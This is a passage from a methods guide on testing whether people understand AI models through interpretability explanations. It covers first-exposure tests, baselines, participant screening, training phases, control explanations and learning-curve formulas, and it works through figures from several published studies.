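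A first-exposure test should show each participant each feature only once. Borowski and colleagues did not do this in their first experiment. Each participant saw the same 45 features in all three conditions (with synthetic references, with photographs and with none), though with different test images, and got feedback after every answer. Some of the answers that produced the 82% and 92% scores therefore came from people who had already seen the feature. The researchers alternated the order of the synthetic and photographic blocks across participants, which keeps the comparison between the two fair, but neither figure is purely a first-exposure score. They also repeated a few trials exactly at the end, and many participants remembered them.

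To avoid learning effects, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) never showed a feature twice within a task and barred workers from returning. Technical problems let some workers back in anyway, so the researchers discarded the affected data and recruited replacements. For this reason alone, 10,570 responses failed the quality checks. Online studies of this kind would therefore benefit from checking worker identities again after data collection.

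### What the nine models scored

The simplest score is the share of correct answers. With photographs as references, participants answered about 80% of the questions correctly for each of the nine models, and none was easier to understand than InceptionV1, which was by then almost a decade old. The newer models had up to 13 times as many parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Synthetic references were less helpful than photographs for every model the researchers tested with both.

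Zimmermann and colleagues released the answers as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability. It contains the images and more than 130,000 responses, each with the participant's choice, confidence and reaction time. About 76,000 responses passed every quality check, and the rest are marked as rejected. The researchers hoped that others would use the data to build automatic measures, since testing every feature of InceptionV1 with people would cost around $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel later presented such a measure in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), and it correlates well with the human scores.

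### When guessing gives more than 50%

People who don't understand the feature can still score above the 50% expected from guessing. Participants in the first experiment had already told Borowski and colleagues about a shortcut. If one test image clearly resembles the weakly activating references, the other must be the answer. For example, if the weak references all show corn and so does one test image, a participant can pick the other image knowing only that the feature is not a corn detector.

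Colin and colleagues measured how much this shortcut helps participants. For two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, they kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photos from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000), which carry almost no information about what activates the feature. If the test measured only participants' understanding of what the feature responds to, they should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (46 participants, 1,840 trials). Both scores are clearly above chance, and they differ between the two models.

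The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, so ResNet-50 seemed slightly easier to interpret. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline, which reverses the order. Subtracting a baseline is common. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, defines the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it.

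Another common correction divides the gain by the room left above the baseline. It follows from a simple model of guessing, in which a participant either understands the feature and answers correctly, or doesn't and succeeds at the baseline rate b. If k is the share of trials on which they understand, the observed accuracy is k + (1 − k)b, so

k = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b).

For ResNet-50, this gives 23.0 / 40.0, or 57.5%. For ViT-B/32, it gives 26.4 / 46.4, or 56.9%.

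| Way of scoring | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 83% | 80% | ResNet-50 by 3 points |
| Accuracy minus baseline | 23.0 points | 26.4 points | ViT-B/32 by 3.4 points |
| Gain divided by room above baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% | Almost a tie |

The same answers can therefore put either model ahead, or neither, depending on the correction. Subtraction measures how many more questions people get right because of the strong references. Division estimates how often people understood the feature, but only if the all-or-nothing model of guessing is roughly true. Both are reasonable, so a researcher who chooses between them after seeing the results can also choose which model comes out ahead. Researchers should choose the correction before collecting data, and publish the raw accuracy and the baseline so that readers can try the alternative.

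The 3.4-point lead after subtraction could also be due to sampling error. Its margin of error would be about 3.7 points even if every answer were independent, so the two models may be equally interpretable.

The 60.0% and 53.6% baselines may also be the wrong ones. The control group still saw nine weakly activating images for each feature, which were half of the original explanation. Those images told participants a little about what the feature does not respond to, so subtracting the control score removes the effect of that knowledge as well as the effect of guessing. A group with no reference images would be a better baseline for measuring the value of the whole explanation, while Colin and colleagues' control is better for measuring what the strongly activating images add.

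### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues later replaced the two-image choice with two tasks that have no wrong answer to eliminate. In the first, the participant studies an explanation of a feature and then clicks on the part of a new photograph where the feature should respond most. In the second, the participant writes a short description of the feature and rates their confidence from 1 to 5.

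They also changed what counts as a feature. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so a participant could fail because the unit has no single meaning. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, had compared single units with directions found by dictionary learning, a family of methods that try to separate such mixtures. In the new study, they used one of these methods, the sparse autoencoder, which represents the network's activity as a combination of a few features out of thousands.

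The questions for every model came from the same 559 photographs, to make the comparison between models fair. For each photograph, there was one question about each of the three features that contributed most to the model's classification. This gave 1,677 questions per model, covering between 545 and 1,305 different features depending on the model. The explanation of a feature consisted of a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps of where it responded in each.

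Scoring a click requires some care. A heatmap for the new photograph gives each point a value. Let p be the share of the image with values no higher than the value at the click, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 · p / m, if p is below m,

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise.

A click on the strongest point scores 1, and a click on a point of average strength scores 0.5. If a feature responds only in a small area, so that its average value is higher than 80% of the image (m = 0.8), a click on a point stronger than 90% of the image scores 0.75. The same click scores 0.90 for a feature that responds over a wider area, with m = 0.5.

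Colin and colleagues describe this score as anchored to chance, which is slightly misleading because someone who clicked at random would average 0.75 − 0.5m, or 0.50 for the diffuse feature and 0.35 for the concentrated one. Real people also don't click at random. Many would click on the main object, and the study with covered photographs showed how well people can do by clicking there without any explanation. Colin and colleagues did not report a group who clicked without seeing an explanation, so it is unknown how much of the score comes from the explanation.

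A separate AI model that compares text with images scored each description's plausibility by measuring how well it matched the feature's strongest examples. Another model scored agreement by measuring how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. Neither score shows that a description is correct. For example, ten people can agree on "dog's ear" when the feature responds to a texture that dogs' ears have.

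About 440 people took part through Prolific, an online recruitment service. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the checks. All six models were vision transformers, a common type of image-recognition network. Two (ViT-S and ViT-B) were trained on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data for use in many tasks.

| Model | Click score (median, out of 100) | Click score with a second heatmap method | Plausibility | Agreement | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
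|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labelled photographs) | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (labelled photographs, smaller) | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models of similar size on clicks, plausibility and agreement, but the size of its lead depends on the heatmaps used for scoring. The main scores compare clicks with heatmaps from a method called RISE. RISE also produced the heatmaps in the explanation, so participants got credit for learning any peculiarities it has. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with another method, ViT-B's lead over CLIP and DINOv3 shrank from about 6 points to about 1.5. Its leads over SigLIP and DINOv2 remained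 large, so readers can rely on those.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their results, as ratings had been in Hase and Bansal's study. They were most confident about DINOv2, which ranked last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30).

Six models are too few to support Colin and colleagues' further conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to how capable a model is. Their interpretability measures correlated with accuracy at classifying images at −0.48 to −0.60, and with accuracy at dividing an image into labelled regions at −0.54 to −0.77. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but with six models only a very strong one would be. The data are compatible with either no relationship or a substantial trade-off.

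The most promising finding is that models whose features respond in concentrated areas scored higher (a correlation of 0.91 with the click score). The scoring formula can't easily explain this, because it penalizes imprecise clicks more when a feature is concentrated. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may do worse because they have developed "superhuman" features that people can't readily understand. A test lasting 10 to 13 minutes can't show whether people could learn to understand those features with more exposure.

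### First exposure to the feature but not to the task

A participant in the 2023 study saw each feature once, but answered 40 scored questions in the same format about the same model, with feedback after each. The fortieth answer is still a first-exposure judgement about its feature, but by then the participant has had 39 scored trials, plus practice and attention checks, to learn how such questions work. Most of Borowski and colleagues' participants said they changed their strategy during the experiment, and lay people in particular said feedback helped them find new strategies. They could learn, for example, to eliminate the wrong image first, which raises the score without improving their understanding of the feature.

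The easiest remedy is to give feedback only during practice and not on the scored trials, as Zimmermann and colleagues did in 2021. Researchers should also show the features in a different random order to each participant, so that no feature benefits from always coming last. They should then compare accuracy on the first ten questions with accuracy on the last ten. If the two differ much, the average describes neither a newcomer nor a practised user. For the bank's customers, the relevant answers are the first few, and a study may need many more participants to measure them well.

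### What screening does to the score

Researchers also use practice questions to decide whose answers to include. In the experiments on alien meals and medicines, Narayanan and colleagues excluded anyone who failed both sets of practice questions, as Lage and colleagues had. Between 70 and 88 of every 100 participants remained in each experiment, and 452 of 600 remained overall. Narayanan and colleagues wanted to remove people who were rushing through to get paid, but acknowledged that the rule might artificially raise accuracy because it kept those who could already do the task reasonably well.

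Excluding people who fail the practice questions can raise the published score a lot. Suppose 75 of 100 people pass and then score 85% on average, while the other 25 were trying their best and would have averaged 55%. The published figure is 85%, but the average for all 100 would be 77.5%. If the explanation is for the general public, the second figure is closer to what its designers need to know.

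Uneven screening is worse, because it can create a difference between groups. In the 2021 study with covered photographs, participants who saw references had to repeat the practice questions until they got a whole block right. Participants without references did not, because their practice questions had no obvious answer. The screening may therefore explain part of the gap between 60% and 67%. Giving both groups the same entrance test, on questions that everyone can answer without an explanation, would have avoided the problem.

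Researchers should exclude participants who fail an attention check, such as a catch trial that repeats a reference image, because they aren't looking. They should keep participants who fail a practice question that requires working out what a feature detects, or at least report the score with and without them. These participants find the explanation hard to understand, and their difficulty is part of what the study is supposed to measure. The 2023 dataset allows this comparison because it includes the 57,310 responses that the researchers rejected.

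## Running a test after training

A test after training starts with a learning phase in which participants learn how the model behaves, whereas a first-exposure test is designed so that people learn as little as possible during the session. After the learning phase, participants predict what the model will do with new cases, and only those predictions count towards the score. Most of the design work goes into the learning phase and into deciding whom to compare the participants with.

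### How participants learn

The simplest learning phase is a set of examples with the model's answers. Hase and Bansal used 16, which participants read at their own pace. Reading the examples takes only minutes, and everyone sees the same material, but participants don't have to do anything with it. If someone later scores at chance, the researcher can't tell whether that person studied the examples and failed to learn from them or barely looked at them.

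In training with feedback, the participant predicts the model's answer to each example and then sees the actual answer. This makes participants commit to a guess and gives the researcher a record of their progress. The drawback is that participants also learn about the model from every trial, independently of the explanation.

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, measured how much people learn from feedback alone. Their model answered questions about photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Each of 280 workers on Mechanical Turk got a single question, such as "How many people are there?", with 50 photographs for learning and 50 for the test. Workers who got no feedback predicted the model's exact answer 21% of the time, while those who got feedback during the learning phase reached 51% on the test.

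Some of that gain came from learning which answers the model tends to give. Someone who always named the model's most common answer to the question would have scored 31%. People reached 51%, so they must have learned more about the model, for instance that it counts badly and relies on the general look of the scene. In an easier task, where workers only had to predict whether the model would be right, feedback raised their accuracy from 63% to 76%.

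A tutorial can teach people to read an explanation before they start on the model itself. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, showed participants three videos, each under four minutes long, and tested their comprehension after each one. The videos used the same kind of pictures as the study but with different biases from the ones participants later had to find, so they taught the method without revealing the answers. To get 240 complete responses, the researchers turned away 145 people, including those who failed a comprehension test twice, and later dropped another 48 because of their written answers. They dropped 21 of 80 people in one group and 9 of 80 in another, so the groups they compared were no longer equally selected.

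Participants can also make up their own inputs and see how the model responds. This lets them test a hunch directly instead of waiting for a suitable example. But each participant then sees different evidence, and those with poor hunches may see little that is useful.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tried this with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. The 173 participants first guessed the model's verdict on a review, then edited the text to make the model less confident, while its verdict and confidence updated on the screen. Over 90 minutes, the average participant saw the model's response to about 225 different texts. Every group still predicted the verdict correctly only 53% to 61% of the time, and no explanation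 raised accuracy significantly.

The groups without explanations could also query the model freely, so the study doesn't establish whether querying helps people predict a model. It shows only that adding explanations to querying had no detectable benefit. The accuracy figures also average over all 30 reviews, including the first few, when participants had learned almost nothing, so any improvement towards the end would be hard to see.

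A short tutorial on a different model, followed by predictions with feedback, is sensible for most studies. Free querying is worth adding if the eventual users will also be able to query the model.

### Showing or hiding the explanation during the test

A fraud analyst has the explanation on screen for every alert, so a test for analysts should show it too. But the explanation may contain the answer, as LIME's did in the version Hase and Bansal used. One check is to give a few people the explanation without the input. If they beat chance, the explanation reveals at least part of the answer.

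Hiding the explanation removes this danger, and the score measures what people have learned about the model, but it also measures their memory. Hase and Bansal did not let participants look back at the examples during the test, and some reported that they struggled to retain what they had learned. To reduce this problem, Arora and colleagues shortened the time between learning and testing by giving participants one test review after every two training reviews.

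An explanation can help people while they can see it but teach them little that they can use without it. One of the models in the hotel study added up a weight for each word. Participants who could see those weights as highlights edited 37% of the training reviews in ways that reversed the model's verdict, compared with 8% for participants without highlights. On the test reviews, where nobody had highlights, the figures were 16% for those who had trained with them and 15% for those who had not.

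Another explanation in the same study had a lasting effect. The researchers trained a simple word-weight model to imitate BERT, a neural network for text, and listed the 20 words the simple model associated most strongly with each verdict. Participants who had seen this list along with highlights reversed BERT's verdict on 32% of the test reviews, compared with 12% for people who had seen neither. The list probably helped because it describes BERT's behaviour in general, so people can apply it to any review, unlike highlights, which describe a single case.

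Researchers who have enough test cases can show participants the explanation on half of them and hide it on the rest. They should then report the two scores separately.

### The two comparison groups

Since people learn so much from watching a model's answers, every test run after training needs a baseline group that gets the same cases and feedback but no explanations. Chandrasekaran and colleagues included one when they tested three explanations: a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (without naming them), and two kinds of heatmap. None made a significant difference to people who also got feedback. Without the baseline group, the researchers could have compared trained people with heatmaps (about 51%) to untrained people without them (21%) and credited the heatmaps with the 30-point difference.

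The researchers also tried two variations. In one, they showed the explanations only during learning. In the other, they showed them only at test, to people who had received no feedback. Neither made a significant difference. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

A baseline can be hard to beat even when it shows people only the model's outputs. In the experiment by Sixt and colleagues, participants judged which of five attributes of block-shaped animals, such as colour or leg position, mattered to a model that sorted the animals into two species. This task differs from forward simulation, but it also needs a baseline. One group saw only 50 pictures, sorted by the model's verdict and confidence, and judged 81% of the attributes correctly. A second group saw counterfactuals, pictures altered step by step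 to change the model's verdict, and scored 85%, which was not significantly better.

A third group saw pictures with highlighted regions that supposedly corresponded to concepts inside the model. They scored 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so an explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation. The counterfactuals helped more participants notice that colour mattered (82% against 59%), but they also misled some people. Fewer participants correctly dismissed the background (79% against 96%), because the altered pictures also changed it slightly.

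The other comparison group should see a control explanation, which looks like the real one but carries no information. For a heatmap, the researcher could highlight a random region or use the heatmap from another case. People who have something extra to look at may spend longer on each case or try harder, and that alone could raise their scores. A no-explanation baseline can't rule this out. Hase and Bansal, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, and Arora and colleagues all had a no-explanation baseline, but none included a control explanation.

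A control explanation is not enough by itself either, because people may believe it. If a random heatmap draws their attention to the wrong place, they will do worse than people with no heatmap, and the real explanation will look good by comparison. The invented scores below show why a study needs both a group with a control explanation and a group with no explanation.

| Real explanation | Control explanation | No explanation | Likely interpretation |
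|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 65% | The content of the explanation helps |
| 80% | 80% | 65% | Having something to look at helps, whatever its content |
| 65% | 50% | 65% | The control misleads people and the real explanation adds nothing |
| 50% | 50% | 65% | Both explanations distract people from what they could learn by watching the model |

### Separate groups or the same people twice

Testing the same people before and after they see explanations takes fewer participants, because each person's general ability affects both scores and largely cancels out. Hase and Bansal did this with 32 undergraduates, who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some came back for a second test with different data and a different method, for a total of 39 tests.

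That was still too few for five explanation methods. On forward simulation, accuracy before explanations was about 70%. LIME added 5.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9 points, and the other four methods changed accuracy by between −2.6 and +0.9 points. None of these changes was significant. Across all the ways Hase and Bansal grouped the data, 2 of 20 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. One was for LIME on the income data, and the other was for a method that explains a prediction by pointing to a similar known case, in the test with edited inputs. The study probably could not measure most of the effects precisely, and Hase and Bansal urge caution because of the wide margins.

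When the same participants take a test before and after seeing explanations, any gain from practice makes the explanations look more effective than they are. Researchers can't reverse the order, because participants can't unlearn the explanations. Testing separate groups with and without explanations avoids this problem, but the groups may differ in ability by chance.

The best design combines the two. Both groups take a test before and after the learning phase, but only one of them sees explanations. The effect of the explanation is then

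(after − before, with explanations) − (after − before, without explanations).

If the explanation group improves from 62% to 75% and the other group from 60% to 68%, practice accounts for 8 of the explanation group's 13 points and the explanation accounts for the other 5.

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, used a similar structure to compare two ways of presenting explanations. Their 200 lay participants predicted incomes in an initial test, went through a learning phase, and then predicted the model's answers in a final test. Participants who chose questions and got answers in a chat window did better in the final test than those who got all the explanations at once in a report. Both groups had the same practice, so practice alone can't explain the difference. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't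 measure how much either format helped.

### How accurate the explanation has to be

Baer and colleagues gave feedback during learning, kept the heatmap on screen during the test, and used separate groups of participants. The peak or valley that determined the class covered 15% of the curve's length and appeared at a random place, so participants could not infer the class from the heatmap's position.

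The four groups differed only in the position of the heatmap. In one group it fully covered the peak or valley, and in the other three it was shifted to one side so that 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area was correct. Colour and smoothness stayed the same, so participants could not tell a good heatmap from a poor one by its appearance.

All 200 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and half finished in about 12 minutes or less. Only a third of the participants had a technical background. The four groups in the published table of participants add up to 66 people with a technical background and 134 without, but the total row appears to swap the two numbers.

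| Correct share of the heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. It had little room to fall further between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a further drop of 10 percentage points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85%, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

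The researchers had planned for about 50 people per group, assuming that scores would have a standard deviation of 0.173, but in the group with fully correct heatmaps it was 0.237. With the spread they found, a study would need about 125 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6.6 points. Similar tests are likely to have this problem, because training tends to increase the spread when some people catch on and others don't.

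The participants who saw fully correct heatmaps were sharply split. Of these, 23 scored at least 0.80, and if they averaged 0.90, the other 28 averaged about 0.52, close to chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 0.75. Guessing on 20 trials would produce a standard deviation of 0.11, not much less than the standard deviation in these two groups, so most of their members were probably guessing. More accurate heatmaps mainly increased the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

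The learning phase shows when this happened. Baer and colleagues plotted cumulative accuracy, the share of correct answers over all the training trials so far. The average for the group with fully correct heatmaps was reliably above chance by trial 7 and stayed there. The averages for the other three groups were never reliably above chance during the 20 training trials. With 51 people, an average of only about 56% after seven trials would be reliably above chance, so the group's progress was detectable by trial 7 even though many individuals had learned nothing by then.

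Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 14 of 51 people could name the rule. In the 85% group, 17 people named it, but they were less able to use it. Of those 17, 8 scored at least 0.80, compared with 12 of the 14 in the first group. Baer and colleagues suggest that short written answers are hard to classify, so a brief mention of "peaks" may have counted as knowing the rule. People may also have known the rule but applied it to the wrong bump because the heatmap was slightly off.

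Scores at 70% and 55% may have been near chance because the heatmaps contained too little information, or because they drew attention away from a peak that people could otherwise have found. A group that saw only the curves would have helped to separate these possibilities, and a heatmap in a random position would have been a natural control explanation.

### A guided hour with a language model

The studies so far tested whether people could learn about fairly simple classifiers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gave people without a formal background in AI a guided session with the internals of a 70-billion-parameter language model. The tool displays the words closest to the model's internal state at each stage of processing. The user can drag one of these states into a run on another prompt and see whether the output changes. For example, moving a state from a sentence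 about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum can make the model place the Colosseum in Paris.

In the study, 32 people used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models are built. The session took about an hour, including surveys. Afterwards, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text. The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group averaged 8.66. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so the comparison was inconclusive.

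The researchers didn't test participants before the session, to save time and avoid hinting at the material, so they can't tell whether the groups differed from the start. They may have, because the Transformer Explainer group was noticeably more interested in learning about AI. Every group also used a tool, so the scores don't show how much participants learned from either one.

A quarter of the difference between the groups came from one question that relied on the term "weights", which Transformer Explainer teaches and the PatchLens tutorial doesn't. A fair test has to use only terms that every group has seen. This test also measured general knowledge about language models, and a person can know that a model produces text one piece at a time without being able to predict what a particular model will write.

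The clearest result was that 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users, even though both tools accepted any text. Many PatchLens users adapted prompts from the tutorial, for instance by making up their own arithmetic patterns. People may not query a model even when they can, so a study that offers querying should record what each participant tried. Demonstrating a few good queries first may also help.

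PatchLens users more often reported trouble with the controls, while Transformer Explainer users more often complained about jargon. PatchLens users therefore spent some of the session learning the interface. A longer session might have given a different result, but the study has no data on that.

### How to recognise a failed test

If the explanation leaks the answer, accuracy will be high from the first trial, before feedback could have helped much, and will hardly rise afterwards. A very clear explanation can produce the same pattern, so the check with people who see only the explanation is useful. Hase and Bansal criticise three earlier studies, including one by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, for asking people to predict the same cases that the explanations described. But a leak can't have created a false benefit in the study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, because the explanations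 produced no detectable benefit.

Participants may also remember cases instead of learning how the model works. Higher accuracy on repeated cases, or near-copies of them, than on new ones suggests this. Mindlin and colleagues reused the ten cases from their initial test in the final test, and used modified versions of them in the learning phase. A participant who remembered the model's verdict on a modified version could have given the same answer in the final test without understanding the reason for it. The simplest remedy is to prepare two sets of cases of similar difficulty. Half the participants get the first set before training and the second afterwards, and the rest get them in the opposite order. Neither set should resemble the training cases too closely.

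An order effect is a difference in a condition's score that depends on whether the condition comes first or second. Researchers usually alternate the order to control for this, but that works less well when both conditions involve the same model, because people carry over what they have learned. Researchers who want to test each person in both conditions should use two different models and vary between participants which model comes with the explanation. Within each phase, they should shuffle the cases for each participant, as in a first-exposure test.

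Fatigue lowers accuracy while learning raises it, so scores can stay flat over a long session even when both are happening. Tired participants answer faster without becoming more accurate, and they start to miss easy questions. A few very easy cases, spread evenly through the session, will show when this begins. The risk is greatest in long sessions, such as the 90-minute one in Arora and colleagues' study, but fatigue can also affect shorter ones. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants left before finishing, and the analysis included only the cases that people had answered both before and after explanations.

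Researchers should also compare how many people quit in each group. People who have to predict a model's output without an explanation may find the task tedious, and if the less motivated ones leave, those who remain will be unusually persistent. Their higher scores will then make the explanation look less helpful than it is.

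## Drawing and reading a learning curve

A single test after training measures accuracy at one amount of practice. To find out how much more practice would help, or whether less would be enough, researchers test people several times and plot accuracy against practice. Three numbers describe the usual shape of this learning curve. The starting level *a* is accuracy before any practice, the ceiling *c* is the level where accuracy stops rising, and the learning rate *r* determines how quickly accuracy rises from *a* to *c*.

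### From the curve to hours of practice

A common formula for the curve is

A(n) = c − (c − a)·exp(−r·n),

where A(n) is accuracy after n units of practice, which can be trials or hours. With no practice, the exponential term equals 1 and accuracy is a. As n grows, the term shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches c. Each unit of practice closes the same share of the remaining gap, so people improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

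An employer usually wants to know how long people must practise to reach a target accuracy T. Setting A(n) equal to T gives c − T = (c − a)·exp(−r·n). Solving for n gives

n = (1/r)·ln((c − a)/(c − T)).

The formula works only for targets between a and c, because no amount of practice takes people past the ceiling.

In the earlier invented example, people using explanation B start at 55% accuracy and reach 85% after ten hours. If 85% is the ceiling and the learning rate is 0.5 per hour, each hour closes 39% of the remaining gap. Reaching 80% then takes (1/0.5)·ln(30/5), or 3.6 hours. Reaching 84% takes 6.8 hours, so the next 4 points take almost as long as the first 25.

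The time people need to reach 80% depends heavily on the ceiling. If the ceiling were 82%, they would need 5.2 hours, and if it were 79%, they would never reach it. The ceiling is often the hardest of the three numbers to measure, because few studies last long enough for people to stop improving.

Explanation A started at 65% and levelled off at 68%. With the same learning rate, the two curves cross at 66% after 55 minutes. A researcher who tested people after half an hour would choose A, and one who tested them after two hours would choose B.

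Some researchers estimate the starting level by extending the fitted curve backwards. *Target templates and the time course of distractor location learning*, a study of how people learn to ignore distracting objects on a screen, places the starting level at an imaginary block 0 before the experiment began. This estimate depends on the formula being right about the earliest practice, when accuracy changes fastest, so it is safer to test participants before any practice.

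### Exponential curves and power laws

The main rival to the exponential is the power law. For accuracy, it can take the form

A(n) = c − (c − a)·(1 + n)^(−r).

Each trial on an exponential learning curve closes a fixed share of the remaining gap between current and final performance. That share shrinks with practice if the curve follows a power law, so people keep improving for a very long time but more and more slowly.

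The choice between an exponential and a power law matters most when researchers predict beyond their data. Suppose people start at 55%, have a ceiling of 85% and reach 70% after ten trials. Both formulas can fit these facts exactly, but the exponential predicts people will reach 80% after 26 trials, while the power law predicts it will take about 490.

In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted the exponential and the power law to each person's results separately in 17 data sets, and the exponential fitted most people's results better. Psychologists had previously thought that the evidence clearly favoured the power law. In 1981, Newell and Rosenbloom had compared the two formulas on 15 data sets averaged over participants, and the power law fitted all 15 better.

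*Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) explains how averaging people's learning curves can produce a power law that fits no individual. Everyone contributes to the early improvement in the average, but only slow learners contribute to the later improvement, because the fast ones have already finished improving. Improvement in the average therefore slows more than any individual's improvement does.

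Neither formula allows for a slow start, in which people make little progress until they work out what to do. Evans and colleagues added a delay, τ. Adapted to accuracy, their delayed exponential is

A(n) = c − (c − a)·(τ + 1)/(τ + exp(r·n)).

With τ = 0, the delayed exponential is the ordinary exponential. With τ = 20 and the same r, people take about 4.5 times as long to get halfway to the ceiling. The delayed exponential did best in a clear majority of the tasks that Evans and colleagues examined. But all of this work was about how fast people respond, and accuracy on a forced-choice test may follow a different curve.

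Individual curves often don't follow any of these formulas closely. Donner and Hardy (2015, *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*) analysed 25,280 curves, each with 500 measurements of one person on one task. Several power laws joined end to end fitted the curves better than a single one. Performance typically dropped briefly where two pieces met, then rose above its earlier level, which is consistent with people switching to a better strategy. A short dip in an interpretability study may therefore be a sign of progress, and a researcher who stopped measuring during the dip would underestimate what people could learn.

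When training runs over several days, the learning curve can also reflect forgetting between sessions and quick relearning at the start of a new one. *Estimating the Trial-by-Trial Learning Curve in Perceptual Learning with Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separates both effects from general learning. If people forget overnight and relearn in the first ten minutes, a test at the start of each day will give lower scores than one at the end. Researchers should test at the same point in every session, and choose that point to match how people will use the tool.

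### A score that includes practice

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues made practice part of how they scored an explanation. They recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk for sessions of about five to eight minutes and analysed data from the 723 who passed a practice session, a quiz about the instructions and three catch trials.

In each of three rounds, each participant studied five pictures with the AI's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. The explanation appeared only with the five examples, which stayed available during that round's test.

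The researchers compared eight groups of about 30 people on each of three tasks, with each participant in only one group. Six groups saw attribution maps, with a different method for each group. The seventh saw no explanation. The eighth saw a control explanation, a map of what stands out to the human eye in the picture, made without using any information about the AI.

To score an explanation after K examples, Colin and colleagues divide the accuracy of the people who saw it by the accuracy of the people who studied the same examples without it:

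Utility-K = accuracy with the explanation / accuracy without it.

A score of 1 means the explanation made no difference, and a score of 1.2 means people were right 20% more often with it. K was 5, 10 or 15, and the researchers combined the three scores into a single number, Utility, the area under the Utility-K curve.

In the first task, the AI distinguished huskies from wolves but had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. It got half of the pictures used in the task wrong, so anyone who always named the right animal would score 50%. The table shows five of the eight groups. Saliency marks the pixels to which the AI's output is most sensitive, Integrated Gradients adds up this sensitivity as the picture fades in, and Grad-CAM produces a coarser map from a late layer of the network.

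| Group | Accuracy after 5, 10 and 15 examples (%) | Utility-5 | Utility-10 | Utility-15 | Published Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 55.7, 66.2, 62.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Control explanation | 53.3, 61.0, 61.4 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Saliency | 53.9, 69.6, 73.3 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4, 72.8, 73.2 | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.15 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6, 85.7, 84.1 | 1.39 | 1.29 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

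Participants who saw Grad-CAM explanations outperformed the no-explanation group by a statistically significant margin, as did those who saw Occlusion or SmoothGrad, two methods not in the table. Participants who saw Saliency or Integrated Gradients did not perform significantly better than the no-explanation group.

The control group's low scores don't adequately support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The control group averaged 3 points less than the group with no explanation, a difference of only about one standard error. In the second task, where the AI distinguished two families of leaves, the control group did slightly better.

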